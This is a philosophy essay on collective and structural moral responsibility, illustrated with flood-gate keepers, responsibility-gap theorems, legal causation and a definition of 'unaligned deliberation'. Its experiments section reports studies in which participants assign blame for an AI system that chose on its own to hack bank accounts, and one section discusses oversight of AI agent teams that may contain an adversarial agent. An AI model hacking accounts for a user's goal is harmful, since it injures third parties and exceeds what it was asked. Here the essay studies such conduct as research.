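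The structural account can offer its own explanation. When both keepers are idle, some combination of choices open to people who knew of the danger would have kept the valley dry. When the west gate has rusted shut, no combination would have. The difference lies in whose choices the flood depended on, not in any rule or custom. The account also covers a case that Sartorio's argument doesn't, in which the west keeper had no way of knowing about the river. The two keepers controlled both gates, but only the east keeper knew of the danger, so the east keeper is responsible for not trying but not for the flood, just as if the west gate had rusted shut.

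### Responsibility gaps

The computer scientist Pavel Naumov and his co-authors use the strictest reading of avoidability as their test of responsibility, so an agent must at some point have been able to guarantee prevention. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, represent a decision as a tree. Agents choose at each branching point, and each path ends in a result. Let *P*ₐ be the set of points from which agent *a* can guarantee that the bad outcome doesn't occur. We can work it out backwards from the ends of the tree:

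- An end point is in *P*ₐ if the bad outcome has not occurred there.
- A branching point is in *P*ₐ if *a* has an action there that leads only to points in *P*ₐ, whatever the others choose.

An agent is responsible for a bad result *v* if the path to *v* passes through a point in *P*ₐ. The responsibility gap is then

*G* = {*v* : *v* is bad, and for every agent *a*, no point on the path to *v* is in *P*ₐ}.

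If the keepers choose without seeing each other's gates, the tree for the both-gates case has one branching point and four results. Opening the east gate can lead to a dry valley or a flood, depending on the west gate. The same is true of opening the west gate, so the branching point is in neither keeper's set. All three floods are therefore in the gap, including the one that occurs when only the east keeper stays at her card game. Being in the gap means that neither keeper alone could have guaranteed a dry valley, which leaves open whether anyone is responsible for the flood.

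Because the definition does not consider fault, it can also make a blameless agent responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes an uncle of Naumov's who braked at a yellow light and broke his neck when a lorry hit his car from behind. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so only the uncle could have guaranteed a different result, by driving on. By the definition he alone is responsible for the collision, though he was trying to obey the law.

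### Which procedures have no gaps

Naumov and Tao's main theorem concerns procedures that end in "yes" or "no" and in which everyone knows what has happened so far. They call an agent a dictator at a point in the tree if that agent can guarantee either answer from there. They prove that a procedure leaves no gap if and only if every path through it passes a point where some agent is a dictator. The "if" direction holds because, whichever answer results, the dictator could have guaranteed the other.

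They call such a procedure an elected dictatorship, because different paths can have different dictators. In one example, a dean can decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member alone can guarantee a result, but the dean could have, and so is responsible even for the committee's decision. A vice-president who breaks ties between two senators is a dictator only when the senators disagree. If they agree, none of the three alone could have guaranteed the opposite result, so the outcome falls in the responsibility gap.

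The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because it requires a responsible agent for every outcome, welcome or not. In the either-gate case, each keeper can guarantee a dry valley but neither can guarantee a flood, so both are responsible if the valley floods and nobody is responsible if it stays dry. A dictator is therefore unnecessary if we want a responsible agent only for disasters.

Hidden information complicates the definition. Suppose Alice holds out a long and a short straw and Bob draws one. He could have changed the result by drawing the other straw, but he had no way to know which straw was which. Naumov and Tao accept that a responsible agent must also have known how to prevent the outcome, which is close to the knowledge condition of the structural thesis. Under this requirement, the class of procedures without responsibility gaps lies strictly between two versions of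 elected dictatorship adapted to limited knowledge.

### Gaps and diffusion

A procedure can also make several agents responsible for the same result. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion and regard it as a fault, since each agent can blame the others or wait for them to act. The either-gate case has diffusion rather than the gap found in the both-gates case.

Making people choose in a known order often shrinks a gap, because those who choose later know more. In one of Jiang and Naumov's examples, Ann, Bob and Charles will be disqualified from a salsa competition unless Ann's costume matches the colour of at least one of the men's. Each can wear red, white or blue. If they choose independently, nobody can guarantee a match, so nobody is responsible if they are disqualified. If Ann chooses first, the gap closes but responsibility is diffused, since both Bob and Charles can match her and both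 are responsible if neither does. If she chooses last, the gap closes without diffusion, because she can match either man and is the only one responsible if she doesn't.

Anyone who could guarantee prevention when people chose independently still can when they choose in sequence, so no order removes diffusion that was already there. Some gaps also remain whatever the order. In many American states, a prisoner escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor support clemency. If the board refuses first, the governor can't prevent the execution, and the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency either, since the governor might have refused. The same problem arises, with the roles swapped, if the governor decides first. The keepers in the both-gates case are in the same position.

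Checking a large procedure for these faults is hard. Jiang and Naumov study procedures written as logical formulas, in which each agent acts once in a fixed order. They prove that testing for gaps belongs to a harder class of problems than testing for diffusion. Unexpectedly, testing whether a procedure avoids both is only as hard as testing for diffusion alone.

### Higher-order responsibility

In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) try to close the remaining gaps by asking who could have prevented the gap itself. An agent is second-order responsible for a bad outcome in the gap if the agent had a strategy that would have kept the result out of the gap. Suppose the east keeper in the both-gates case chooses first and the west keeper sees what she does.

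| East gate | West gate | Keepers can't see each other | West keeper sees the east gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | shut | gap | west keeper responsible |
| shut | open | gap | gap, east keeper second-order responsible |
| shut | shut | gap | gap, east keeper second-order responsible |

If the east keeper had opened her gate, the west keeper could have guaranteed a dry valley and would have been responsible for any flood that followed. So the east keeper could have prevented a responsibility gap, meaning a flood for which no one is responsible.

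The same step can be repeated. In Jiang and Naumov's example, factories A, B and C each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg in the river kills the fish. The factories decide in that order, and each knows what the earlier ones did.

If only C dumps its pollutant, C could have guaranteed that the fish lived, so C is responsible in the ordinary way. If A refrains and B dumps, the fish die whatever C does. B could not have guaranteed their survival, because C might have dumped, so the result is in the gap. But by refraining, B would have made C responsible for any deaths, so B is second-order responsible. If A dumps, B and C can no longer change the outcome. A could not have guaranteed that the fish lived, or that someone would be responsible in the ordinary way if they died. But by refraining, A could have guaranteed that B or C would be responsible for any deaths at one of those two levels,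 so A is third-order responsible.

Jiang and Naumov prove that, with *n* agents, somebody is responsible at level *n* or below for every bad outcome if each agent acts once, in a known order, and some combination of choices satisfies the rule that defines a bad outcome.

The theorem doesn't help with the original flood, because neither keeper could see the other's gate. Every flood is then in the gap, and neither keeper could make sure of staying out of the gap, because neither could guarantee that there was no flood. The gap stays the same size at every level.

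It is also unclear what someone with higher-order responsibility is responsible for. Jiang and Naumov say it is the fact that no one is accountable. If the east keeper opens first and the west keeper does nothing, somebody is accountable, but the farmers' homes still flood. A simpler reason for holding the east keeper responsible when she shuts her gate first is that her choice made the flood certain. In the three-factory example, this reason picks out the same factory every time, the first to dump.

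### Peer oversight

One can also change who controls what, rather than trace responsibility through an existing procedure. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, say that a procedure has *k*-oversight if at least *k* agents are responsible, in the strict sense, for every harmful outcome. One-oversight means that there is no responsibility gap. Two-oversight requires what Jiang and Naumov call diffusion, but Mohsen and Naumov consider it desirable because if two agents can each guarantee prevention, one can still prevent the harm when the other fails. They are concerned with teams of AI agents, where one agent may be unreliable or may work against the others.

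In the introductory example, three factories on three lakes act in turn. Each must dump its pollutant into one of the two lakes it borders, and two loads in one lake kill the fish there. If the factories have separate owners, fish can die even though no owner alone could have prevented it, which leaves a responsibility gap. A company that owns the first two factories doesn't close the gap, because the third can still dump into a lake that one of them has used. A company that owns the last two closes it, because it can see where the first load went and send one load to each of the other lakes.

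In a larger example with six factories, it takes four loads to kill the fish in a lake. Having a single AI agent direct all six factories gives one-oversight. If one agent directs the first three and another directs the last three, each can spread its own loads so that no lake receives four, which gives two-oversight. Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever some division of control gives *k*-oversight, a division among only *k* agents does too, and they give an efficient method for finding one.

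Their method, applied to the gates with the keepers choosing in turn, shows that the either-gate case allows two-oversight, which the two keepers already provide. The both-gates case allows only one-oversight, and only if one person controls both levers. That person could keep the valley dry alone, but if they were lazy and let it flood, nobody else could prevent it. Having a second responsible agent would require different gates.

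Declaring the west keeper answerable for floods without giving her the second lever would not close a responsibility gap as Mohsen and Naumov define it.

### Measures for individuals and groups

A different approach is to write down what a good measure of responsibility should do and then look for one that does it. Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, do this with trees that also include chance events and uncertainties to which nobody can attach a probability. They measure the responsibility of any group, by which they mean any set of one or more agents, whether or not its members can communicate. Two of their conditions matter most here:

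- No responsibility voids: if nothing but the agents' choices affects the result, and the bad outcome was not inevitable, then some group is at least partly responsible whenever it occurs.
- No unavoidable backward responsibility: every group must have had a strategy at the start that guaranteed it would end up with no responsibility.

Voids would let everyone off, and unavoidable responsibility would hold people to account whatever they did. Heitzig and Hiller compare five measures:

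1. Strict causation holds a group responsible if one of its members made the choice after which the outcome was certain.
2. The guaranteed-likelihood measure asks how far the group raised the lowest probability that the outcome could still have.
3. The worst-case measure asks how far the group raised the lowest worst-case probability it could secure.
4. The risk measure asks how much worse the group's choice could have made things, in some possible situation, than its best choice there.
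5. The negligence measure counts only risk beyond the least that the group could have taken.

The table shows their results for the two conditions and how each measure applies to the both-gates flood. The keepers can't see each other's gates, the tree lists the east keeper's choice first, and the pair counts as a single agent.

| Measure | No voids | No unavoidable responsibility | East keeper | West keeper | Pair |
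|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strict causation | yes | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| guaranteed likelihood | yes | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| worst case | no | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| risk | yes | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| negligence | no | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two measures meet both conditions, but the keepers' scores depend arbitrarily on whose choice the tree lists first. If it listed the west keeper's choice first, she would get the 1 and the east keeper the 0, although neither knew what the other had done. Heitzig and Hiller recognise that the order of hidden choices should not matter, and that it does for some of their measures.

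The risk and negligence measures agree about the keepers, but they differ if we change the river so that the valley stays dry only when exactly one gate is open. Each keeper might then cause a flood whether she opens her gate or leaves it shut. The risk measure therefore gives each of them 1 whatever she does, even if the valley stays dry. The negligence measure gives each of them 0 because neither choice is riskier, so by that measure no individual is responsible if the valley floods.

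Heitzig and Hiller say that this kind of void isn't serious as long as some group is responsible, and that under the worst-case and negligence measures some group always is. This is hard to reconcile with their verdict that both measures fail the condition on voids, which requires only that some group be responsible. They seem to be counting cases in which no individual is responsible as failures. They conclude that none of their measures is clearly the best.

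They ignore predictions about what other agents will do, as they do in their later paper on climate change. By the risk and negligence measures, every voter who supports a bad candidate in a two-way race is fully responsible, even in a landslide, because the vote might have been decisive. By the same measures, a keeper who knows that her colleague hardly ever turns up is as responsible as one whose colleague always does.

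### The pair, each keeper, or no one

A common way to assign responsibility to groups is to blame the smallest group that could have guaranteed that the outcome was prevented. In the both-gates case, that group is the two keepers. But they are strangers on opposite banks, and as a pair they do not meet the structural thesis's first condition for being an agent, because they do not deliberate together and have no shared policy that adapts when the consequences change. A partnership that discussed the river and gave both keepers instructions might qualify.

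In the strangers' case, "the pair is responsible" must be a claim about the two people, or else no one is responsible. Sartorio considers whether a group could be responsible when none of its members is. She thinks the plausible examples are those in which each member has an excuse, such as having been brought up in a society that treats a serious injustice as normal. Neither keeper has such an excuse.

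There are two ways to argue that each keeper is responsible. The first is that each shut gate contributed to the flood, even though opening it alone would have changed nothing. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) defends the general claim that an agent can play a causal role without making a difference, and says that recognising such roles matters for assigning responsibility and blame. His subject is social power, but if the claim is right, the east keeper can't clear herself merely by pointing out that the other gate was also shut. The second argument, Sartorio's, is that neither keeper caused the flood but each is responsible for the joint failure that did.

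Abizadeh's claim fits the structural thesis better. On Sartorio's view, something other than causation has to make each keeper responsible for the joint failure. Her argument is that otherwise nobody would be responsible for something that depends only on people's bad conduct. This assumes that someone must be responsible in such cases, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks nobody is responsible for the both-gates flood. If each shut gate contributed to the flood, the keepers' responsibility follows from what each did, could have done and was in a position to know.

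Sometimes, though, nobody is responsible. Suppose each keeper has good evidence that the other opens her gate on only one dangerous night in fifty. That 2% chance is below the 4% at which opening her own gate becomes worthwhile, so neither has a reasonable alternative on the night to keeping her gate shut. We then have to look at earlier choices. If either could have telephoned the other at a cost of 1, and both would then have opened their gates, she had a reasonable way to prevent the flood and is responsible for not using it. Heitzig and Hiller likewise hold that voters who could have coordinated and didn't are more responsible than voters who had no way to. If the keepers had no way to communicate, the structural thesis implies that no one is responsible for the flood.

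## Can responsibility be settled without convention?

A custom could change whether keepers are responsible when they cannot communicate and each expects the other to stay at home. Suppose the valley expects both keepers to open their gates whenever the river is high, and this raises the chance that each will do so from 2% to 90%. In the both-gates case, opening one gate then saves 900 on average and costs 40, so a keeper who leaves hers shut has passed up a reasonable alternative. Under the structural thesis, she is responsible for the flood, although nobody would have been without the custom.

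Both sides can agree that convention matters, but they disagree about why. In a hypothetical valley with no custom, both keepers happen to be reliable and know this about each other. Each again has a 90% chance of opening her gate, so the structural account implies the same verdict in both valleys. If responsibility has to come from a practice, a keeper who leaves her gate shut is responsible only in the valley with the custom.

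### Strawson on holding people responsible

In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson starts from how much people care about one another's attitudes. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt far more. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar responses reactive attitudes. He then asks what leads people to drop them.

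Strawson divides the usual pleas into two groups. Someone who says "I didn't know" or "I was pushed" is still a responsible agent, but was not fully responsible for this injury. Pleas such as "he's only a child" lead us to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude and see the person as someone to manage, treat or train. We can't reason or quarrel with someone we see entirely in this way.

Russell describes the reactive attitudes as constitutive of responsibility. The best argument for this view is that a purely causal description seems to leave something out. The flood depended on the keeper's choice, and she knew it, but it also depended on the rain, and nothing in the equations explains why anyone should demand an apology from the keeper. If we add that the farmers may resent her and that she owes them an answer, we are describing a practice.

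Yet the pleas Strawson lists closely match the conditions of the structural thesis. Ignorance defeats the knowledge condition, having no alternative defeats avoidability, and a young child fails the agency condition. Strawson also calls the attitudes natural human reactions, which makes them different from a local rule. If people in the valley decided that the miller must answer for floods, the farmers could collect money from him but would find it hard to resent him for water he couldn't have stopped.

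A defender of the structural account can therefore accept that blame is a practice and still hold that facts about choice and dependence make it appropriate. The keeper would be no less responsible for the flood if the farmers were so used to neglect that they no longer resented it. Strawson's account is also mainly about the good or ill will that people show, which can be the same whether or not the valley floods, so it explains blame better than it explains responsibility for outcomes.

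### Adams on responsibility without fault

Adams declines to define responsibility for outcomes in causal terms. He thinks it normally involves causal relations but is primarily a social and moral relationship.

Adams's main example is Ed, a building contractor who agrees to finish a college dormitory by 15 August. Ed plans carefully, but an unlikely combination of strikes, accidents and bad weather delays the work. He still owes the college an apology and an explanation, and he may have to accept a lower payment. Adams says Ed owns the risks of the project. The college gave him the freedom to run it his own way and the chance of a profit, and was counting on him for a finished building rather than his best efforts.

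Under the structural thesis, Ed is not responsible for the delay. All his decisions were reasonable, including signing, since a delay was unlikely at the time. One could reply that Ed has only a role responsibility and a liability to pay. Adams makes this reply easier by saying that the responsibility he means need not be a basis for blame or punishment. But Ed is answerable for how things turned out, and the thesis can't explain why. It is better to admit that the thesis covers one way of being responsible for an outcome and that contracts and promises can create others.

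Adams does not think society can assign responsibility however it likes. In his words, "Responsibilities are not morally compelling just because we say they are." A contract can be unfair, for example if one party bears all the losses and the other gets all the gains. He thinks the moral force of responsibility for outcomes comes largely from people's need to count on one another.

The structural account can represent part of this. Farmers who trust a keeper's promise won't send anyone else to the gate, so the promise makes the flood depend more on her. But this dependence doesn't fully explain Ed's case, because he would still owe the college an apology even if it had kept a spare dormitory ready and lost nothing by the delay.

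### The gardener and the Queen

A more serious challenge is that causation itself may depend on norms. In a version of Helen Beebee's puzzle, a plant dies because no one watered it, and a gardener had promised to water it but forgot. Either the gardener or the Queen of England could have saved the plant by watering it, just as either keeper could have saved the valley in the either-gate case. But people would say that the gardener's omission caused the plant's death and that the Queen's did not.

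Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, discuss a version of this puzzle that involves George Bush and a friend called Mary. They defend Sarah McGrath's answer that an omission causes an outcome only if the omitted act would have been a normal way of preventing it. Watering the plant would have been normal for the gardener but bizarre for the Queen.

Halpern's 2008 paper on defaults builds a similar idea into causal models by ranking situations according to how surprising they are. To show that something is a cause, we may then imagine only changes that lead to a situation no more surprising than the actual one.

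| Situation | Surprise | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| gardener waters, Queen doesn't | 0 | lives |
| neither waters (what happened) | 1 | dies |
| Queen waters, gardener doesn't | 2 | lives |

We may move from the middle row to the top row but not to the bottom row, so only the gardener's omission is a cause.

Whether this brings convention back depends on where the ranking comes from. *Absence and Abnormality* allows for several sources, including what usually happens, what people ought to do, how things should function and local custom. Each has consequences for the keepers:

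- If the ranking follows custom, and custom puts only the east keeper on duty, then only she causes the either-gate flood. If the valley changes the rota, the west keeper becomes the cause, although the gates work exactly as before.
- If it follows frequency, a keeper who hasn't opened her gate in twenty years stops being a cause, because opening it would be surprising.
- If it follows moral requirements, custom plays no part, but we have to know what the keeper ought to have done before we can say whether she caused anything. Causation then can't help to explain why she is responsible.

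The structural account does better without the ranking. Both omissions can then count as causes, and the Queen can be excused because she knew nothing about the plant. But suppose an aide tells her that the gardener has gone away and that one telephone call would save the plant. If the plant is worth the trouble of calling and she lets it die, the thesis implies that she is partly responsible.

Blaming the Queen for not saving the plant perhaps sounds absurd only because it is a plant and she has many other claims on her time. If her call would have saved an abandoned baby, few people would excuse her on the ground that babies were not her job. Unlike the Queen, the gardener also agreed to water the plant, which led its owner not to ask anyone else.

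On this view, norms affect which causes we pick out but do not create causes. A rota may explain why we mention the east keeper first, but it doesn't stop the west gate from working.

### Factual and proximate cause in law

*Causation in (Criminal) Law* (Simester 2017) describes the standard legal approach to causation as two steps. Lawyers first ask whether the act was a factual cause, usually with the but-for test. They then ask whether it was a "proximate" cause, which depends partly on moral considerations such as whether the harm was foreseeable and whether another person freely intervened.

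The second step can give different answers about the same events. In one of Simester's examples, a man beats another and leaves him badly injured in a dangerous part of the city. A member of a rival gang finds the victim and shoots him dead, as the attacker foresaw might happen. In criminal law, the attacker has not killed the victim, but in a civil claim a court would typically hold him liable for the death. The death depended on the beating in the same way under both bodies of law, so that dependence can't explain the difference.

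Some legal writers conclude that "caused" in law means little more than "should be liable". Simester objects that causation would then add nothing to the case for liability. He argues that the law also recognises a core of direct causation, which consists of a continuing chain of physical reactions and involves no norms. He contrasts two stabbings:

- In *Smith*, people dropped the wounded man twice on the way to treatment, and a medical officer then treated him wrongly. The stabbing still caused his death, because he was bleeding from the wound when he died.
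- In *Jordan*, the wound had largely healed, and the victim died from an injection of a drug that he was known not to tolerate. The stabbing was not a direct cause of his death.

The difference between these two deaths doesn't depend on anyone's duties. Simester thinks this difference matters because we tell what one agent did from what another did by tracing such chains, before any question of blame arises. This supports the structural account in the case of a keeper who pulls a lever and floods the valley.

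English law generally punishes an omission, such as a keeper leaving a shut gate shut, only where there was a duty to act. In 1902 a court convicted a railway gatekeeper called Pittwood of manslaughter. His job was to keep the gate at a level crossing shut when trains passed, but he went to lunch and forgot that it was open. A train hit a hay cart and killed one person. A passer-by who had noticed the open gate and walked on would have committed no crime. Since nobody has hired either flood keeper, neither would be liable merely for having a hand on the lever.

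Not every legal duty comes from a job. Parents have duties to their children, and people who create a danger may have a duty to deal with it. In 1983 the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who had fallen asleep while smoking, woken to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. He had a duty to act because he had caused the danger. But Simester says that unless responsibility for omissions requires a duty to intervene, people will be answerable for far too much. The structural thesis instead limits responsibility by the agent's knowledge, the agent's ability, and how burdensome prevention would have been.

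The law's narrower rule has a good justification. Simester argues that if anyone able to prevent a harm might be legally required to do so, people would lose much of their freedom and couldn't easily predict when they would be liable. These are reasons for the state to limit legal liability, but they don't show that the passer-by at the crossing bears no moral responsibility.

Part of the second legal step also appears in the structural thesis, as its knowledge condition. In a New Zealand case, a man left a woman unconscious on a beach below the high-water mark, and the tide drowned her. The court held that he had caused her death. According to Simester, the result would apparently have been different if she had been higher up the beach and a freak wave had drowned her. The knowledge condition can yield the same verdicts without making causation itself depend on what people could foresee.

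### Experiments on ordinary judgements

Norms influence what people call a cause. In an experiment by Henne and colleagues, 65 participants read about Janet and Kate, who both failed to put oil in a machine that then broke down. Janet was supposed to oil it in every version of the story. When Kate was the backup, 92% agreed that her omission had caused the breakdown, but only 21% agreed when nobody expected her to oil it. This is close to the either-gate case, since oil from either woman would have been enough.

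Making Kate the backup may also change what participants assume she knew. A backup has reason to check whether the oil went in, while a colleague with no such task can assume that Janet added it. To isolate the effect of convention, an experimenter could tell participants in both versions that Kate knew the machine was dry.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online studies with 689 recruits from the UK and the US. Participants read about a user and an AI system whose combined conduct led to the hacking of bank accounts. The researchers varied how much each agent decided for itself. Participants rated each agent from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and foreseeability, and judged how likely the loss would have been without that agent's contribution.

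In the first study, 50 people read that the user had only asked the AI system to make money and that the system had chosen to hack the accounts. On average, they rated the system 80 for causality and the user 42. The second study, which recruited 159 people, compared this version with two others.

| Who chose the goal and the means | User: causality | AI system: causality | User: blame | AI system: blame |
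|---|---|---|---|---|
| user chose both | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| user chose the goal, system chose the means | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| system chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The system did the hacking in every version, but participants rated the user as more of a cause when the user had ordered it. In that version, their estimates of how likely the loss would have been without each agent did not differ significantly, so their causality ratings must have reflected something besides perceived dependence. Carro and Lagnado suggest it was autonomy, since a system that follows orders may seem unable to refuse.

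The third study reversed the roles. When an AI system ordered a person to hack the accounts, the person scored over 80 for causality and the system under 60. So people scored higher than the system whether they gave the order or carried it out. When the instruction was only to make money, whichever agent chose to hack scored higher.

The fourth study added a developer to the story, who had either ignored safety test results or never run the tests. Participants rated the developer as a major cause. They gave the user lower ratings than in the second study, especially when the user had only asked for money, but their ratings of the AI system hardly changed.

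The last study divided the AI system into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The average causality rating for a user who had only asked for money was 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single system. Participants were not told that their ratings had to add up to a fixed total.

This result makes it hard to treat the ratings as measurements of causation. The user made the same request in both stories and the same loss followed, so if the ratings measured a real relation between the request and the loss, they shouldn't fall by half because one story gives more detail about the software. The influence of norms on such ratings therefore doesn't show that causation itself depends on norms.

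If such ratings are a guide to our practices, the findings are a problem for the view that those practices constitute responsibility, because the user's responsibility would depend on how finely a storyteller divides up a machine. A defender of convention could answer that a practice includes reflection and correction as well as first reactions, but would then have to say what standard people should use to correct their reactions.

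Carro and Lagnado present their work as a description of people's judgements rather than a theory of who is responsible, and note that the results may not hold outside the UK and the US. The results matter for law, where decisions about causation often rest on common sense. The results also give limited support to the structural thesis as an account of what people care about. In explaining their answers, participants in the first study mentioned intention and foreseeability (26%) and autonomy (20%) more often than broken norms (18%).

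### Does finding a cause already involve a moral judgement?

Reiff goes further in *No Such Thing as Accident*, arguing that we can't find someone causally responsible without also finding them morally responsible, even if they are not at fault in the usual sense. This contradicts the conventional view, on which we find out who is causally responsible and then decide which of those people are morally responsible.

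If so, the structural thesis can't use causation as an independent reason for holding anyone responsible. But the claim has difficult consequences. While filming *The Crow*, the actor Michael Massee killed Brandon Lee when he fired a prop gun that someone else had prepared wrongly. Simester thinks it is simply true that Massee caused the death, although he was not at fault. On Reiff's view, we couldn't say he caused it without finding him morally responsible.

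That is easier to accept if moral responsibility means only having a special reason to offer sympathy or an explanation, as Ed does for the unfinished dormitory, and much harder if it means outcome responsibility, because Massee had no reason to expect the gun to kill. Reiff's claim is more plausible as a claim about the words "it was his doing", which people often use to accuse someone. But an investigator can still establish that pulling the trigger led to the death before deciding whether to accuse anyone.

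### Responsibility for social structures

Some political philosophers base responsibility on a person's place in a social structure, which they take to include markets as well as offices and duties. They are concerned with harms that can arise even if everyone behaves acceptably. Suppose the cheapest cottages in the valley stand on the lowest ground, so every flood ruins the same poor tenants. The landlords charge the usual rents, richer families buy the higher plots, and the council approves whatever the rules permit.

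Iris Marion Young's social connection model applies to cases like this. Young holds that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares responsibility for it (Marin 2024, *Structural Responsibility*). They are not to blame, but they must join with others to change it. What each person should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise.

Marin thinks Young overlooks the power that social positions give people. Around 2000, students campaigning against sweatshops persuaded universities to support organisations that worked for fair labour. Marin thinks they succeeded partly because people saw college students as respectable and knowledgeable. She argues that people are responsible for using the specific kinds of power their positions give them. She also denies that merely benefiting from an injustice makes someone responsible for ending it,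 because people should have that responsibility only if they can change the structure.

This view is closer to the structural thesis than it first appears. Young starts from causal contribution, and Marin requires the power to bring about change. Erck, in *Taking responsibility responsibly*, adds a condition on knowledge. She argues that people who take on such a responsibility must reasonably consider rival explanations of what causes the injustice, since well-meant action can make things worse. For example, a campaign for higher river banks upstream might result in more water flowing into the cottages.

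A causal model can include social positions as facts about how other people would respond. If the council listens to landlords and ignores tenants, a landlord's letter can have an effect that a tenant's can't. The landlord's power is real, even though it exists only because of convention. But responsibility in Young's sense concerns what people should do next, and someone can have it without being responsible for past floods. A tenant who could organise her neighbours may have reason to do so, though she did nothing to put the cottages there.

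### Judging a convention by the harm it permits

The structural account can also be used to criticise a convention. Suppose custom forbids anyone to touch the gates on Sundays, and the river is dangerous on one Sunday a year. In the either-gate case, the valley loses 1,000 a year because of the custom, but would lose only 40 if one gate were opened that day. If custom alone settled responsibility, nobody would be responsible for the Sunday floods. Yet whatever the custom is, a farmer can intelligibly complain that the keepers could have saved her house.

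A defender of convention can reply that the farmer is appealing to another part of the same practice, such as a general expectation that neighbours will help one another. One reading of Strawson supports this reply by holding that nobody can question a whole practice with notions that the practice itself constitutes. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* describes this reading but expresses doubt that it fits his text.

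The water in the farmer's kitchen does not depend on convention, and neither does the fact that an open gate would have kept it out. The thesis does need a moral standard to support the claim that a keeper should give up 40 to spare someone else 1,000, and a defender of convention may say that every such standard is a convention too. The structural account contains no proof that this is wrong, only the argument that people condemn customs, including their own, because of the suffering they cause, which would make little sense if custom were the final authority.

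Some followers of Strawson may accept the test. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson's defence of responsibility as partly consequentialist, so that the results of a practice help to justify it. On that reading, bad results can also count against a practice.

Showing that the Sunday custom does harm gives people in the valley a reason to change it, but doesn't by itself make a keeper who obeyed it responsible for a flood. Her responsibility depends on what she could reasonably have done. The custom is a poor excuse if she would only have been scolded for breaking it. But if her neighbours would have burned down her house, she had no reasonable alternative, and the responsibility falls on the neighbours who kept up the threat, provided they knew what it would lead to and could have dropped it.

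## When is an agent's deliberation unaligned?

A keeper who follows the Sunday custom leaves her gate shut every Sunday, and on most Sundays nothing happens. The damage comes from the habit rather than from a single choice. To judge the habit, we have to look at how she decides over many nights, including those when the valley stays dry.

Here, an agent's deliberation is unaligned if it produces bad outcomes that the agent could have avoided by deliberating differently. The term is not standard in the philosophy of responsibility. It resembles the "misalignment" that AI researchers discuss, though they define that word in several ways.

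We can make the definition exact by comparing expected losses, meaning losses weighted by their probability. Let *L*(*d*) be the expected loss if the agent decides in way *d*, and let *D* be the set of all the ways of deciding open to that agent. The agent's deliberation is then unaligned by

*L*(*d*) − min {*L*(*d*′) : *d*′ in *D*}

This is the expected loss of the agent's own way of deciding minus the expected loss of the best way available to it. The formula is a reconstruction, and decision theorists would recognise it as a kind of regret.

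Suppose one keeper controls the only gate, and opening it always prevents a flood. Heavy rain comes on 5% of nights and causes a flood if the gate is shut. A siren sounds on 80% of nights with heavy rain and on 10% of other nights. As before, a flood costs 1,000 and opening the gate costs 40.

| Way of deciding | Nights she opens | Nights with a flood | Expected loss per night | Excess over the best |
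|---|---|---|---|---|
| never open | 0% | 5% | 50 | 34.6 |
| always open | 100% | 0% | 40 | 24.6 |
| open when the siren sounds | 13.5% | 1% | 15.4 | 0 |

The siren sounds on 13.5% of nights, so opening the gate whenever it sounds loses an average of 5.4 a night. The siren misses heavy rain on 1% of nights, which adds an average loss of 10 a night. When it sounds, the chance of heavy rain is about 30%, so leaving the gate shut would save the 40 lost by opening it but lose 296 on average. When it is silent, the chance is about 1.2%, so opening the gate would lose 40 to prevent an average loss of 12.

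### What a flood shows about the keeper

A keeper who always heeds the siren still has a flood one night in 100, or three or four times a year. Her deliberation isn't unaligned, because no other way of deciding available to her would do better. Under the structural thesis, she isn't responsible for these floods either, since on a silent night she had no reasonable alternative to leaving the gate shut. A keeper who never opens her gate and one who always opens it both lose far more than they need to, even though the first has a dry valley on 19 nights out of 20 and the second never has a flood.

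A flood is still evidence about the keeper. Suppose half the keepers heed the siren and half never open their gates, and we know only whether the valley flooded last night. After a flood, the chance that the keeper on duty never opens her gates rises from 50% to 83%. After a dry night, it falls only to 49%. Knowing whether the siren sounded helps much more. A flood after a warning shows that the keeper didn't heed it, but a flood on a silent night is no evidence of which kind of keeper she is.

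For the same reason, unaligned deliberation doesn't make a keeper responsible for every flood that follows. If a keeper never opens, four of every five floods come after a warning. The fifth comes without one, so it would have happened even if she had heeded the siren.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, similarly argues that an aligned AI system may do harm by accident or because of outside events, and a misaligned one may happen to do none. Unless people settle in advance what they intend, they can also describe almost any bad result as unintended afterwards. Misalignment would then explain every failure and be impossible to test. Großmann recommends the approach of negligence law, which judges conduct by what people could have known at the time.

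Expected loss meets this demand because it uses probabilities from before the outcome. But it still counts consequences, and Großmann objects that we don't know how far into the future to count them. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, and had done just what people wanted. If Transformers later caused great harm, a test based on eventual results would reclassify the system as misaligned. Expected loss avoids this when nobody could have foreseen the harm, but we must still decide how far ahead to count foreseeable effects, such as the wear on the hinges each time the keeper opens her gate.

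### Bad luck, incapacity, ignorance, indifference and weakness of will

A shut gate on the night of a flood can have very different explanations.

| Why the gate stayed shut | Excess loss per night | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| bad luck: she heeds the siren, but it was silent | 0 | a more sensitive siren |
| incapacity: the lever has rusted solid | 0 | repairs |
| ignorance: she has no way of knowing about the danger | 0 | telling her |
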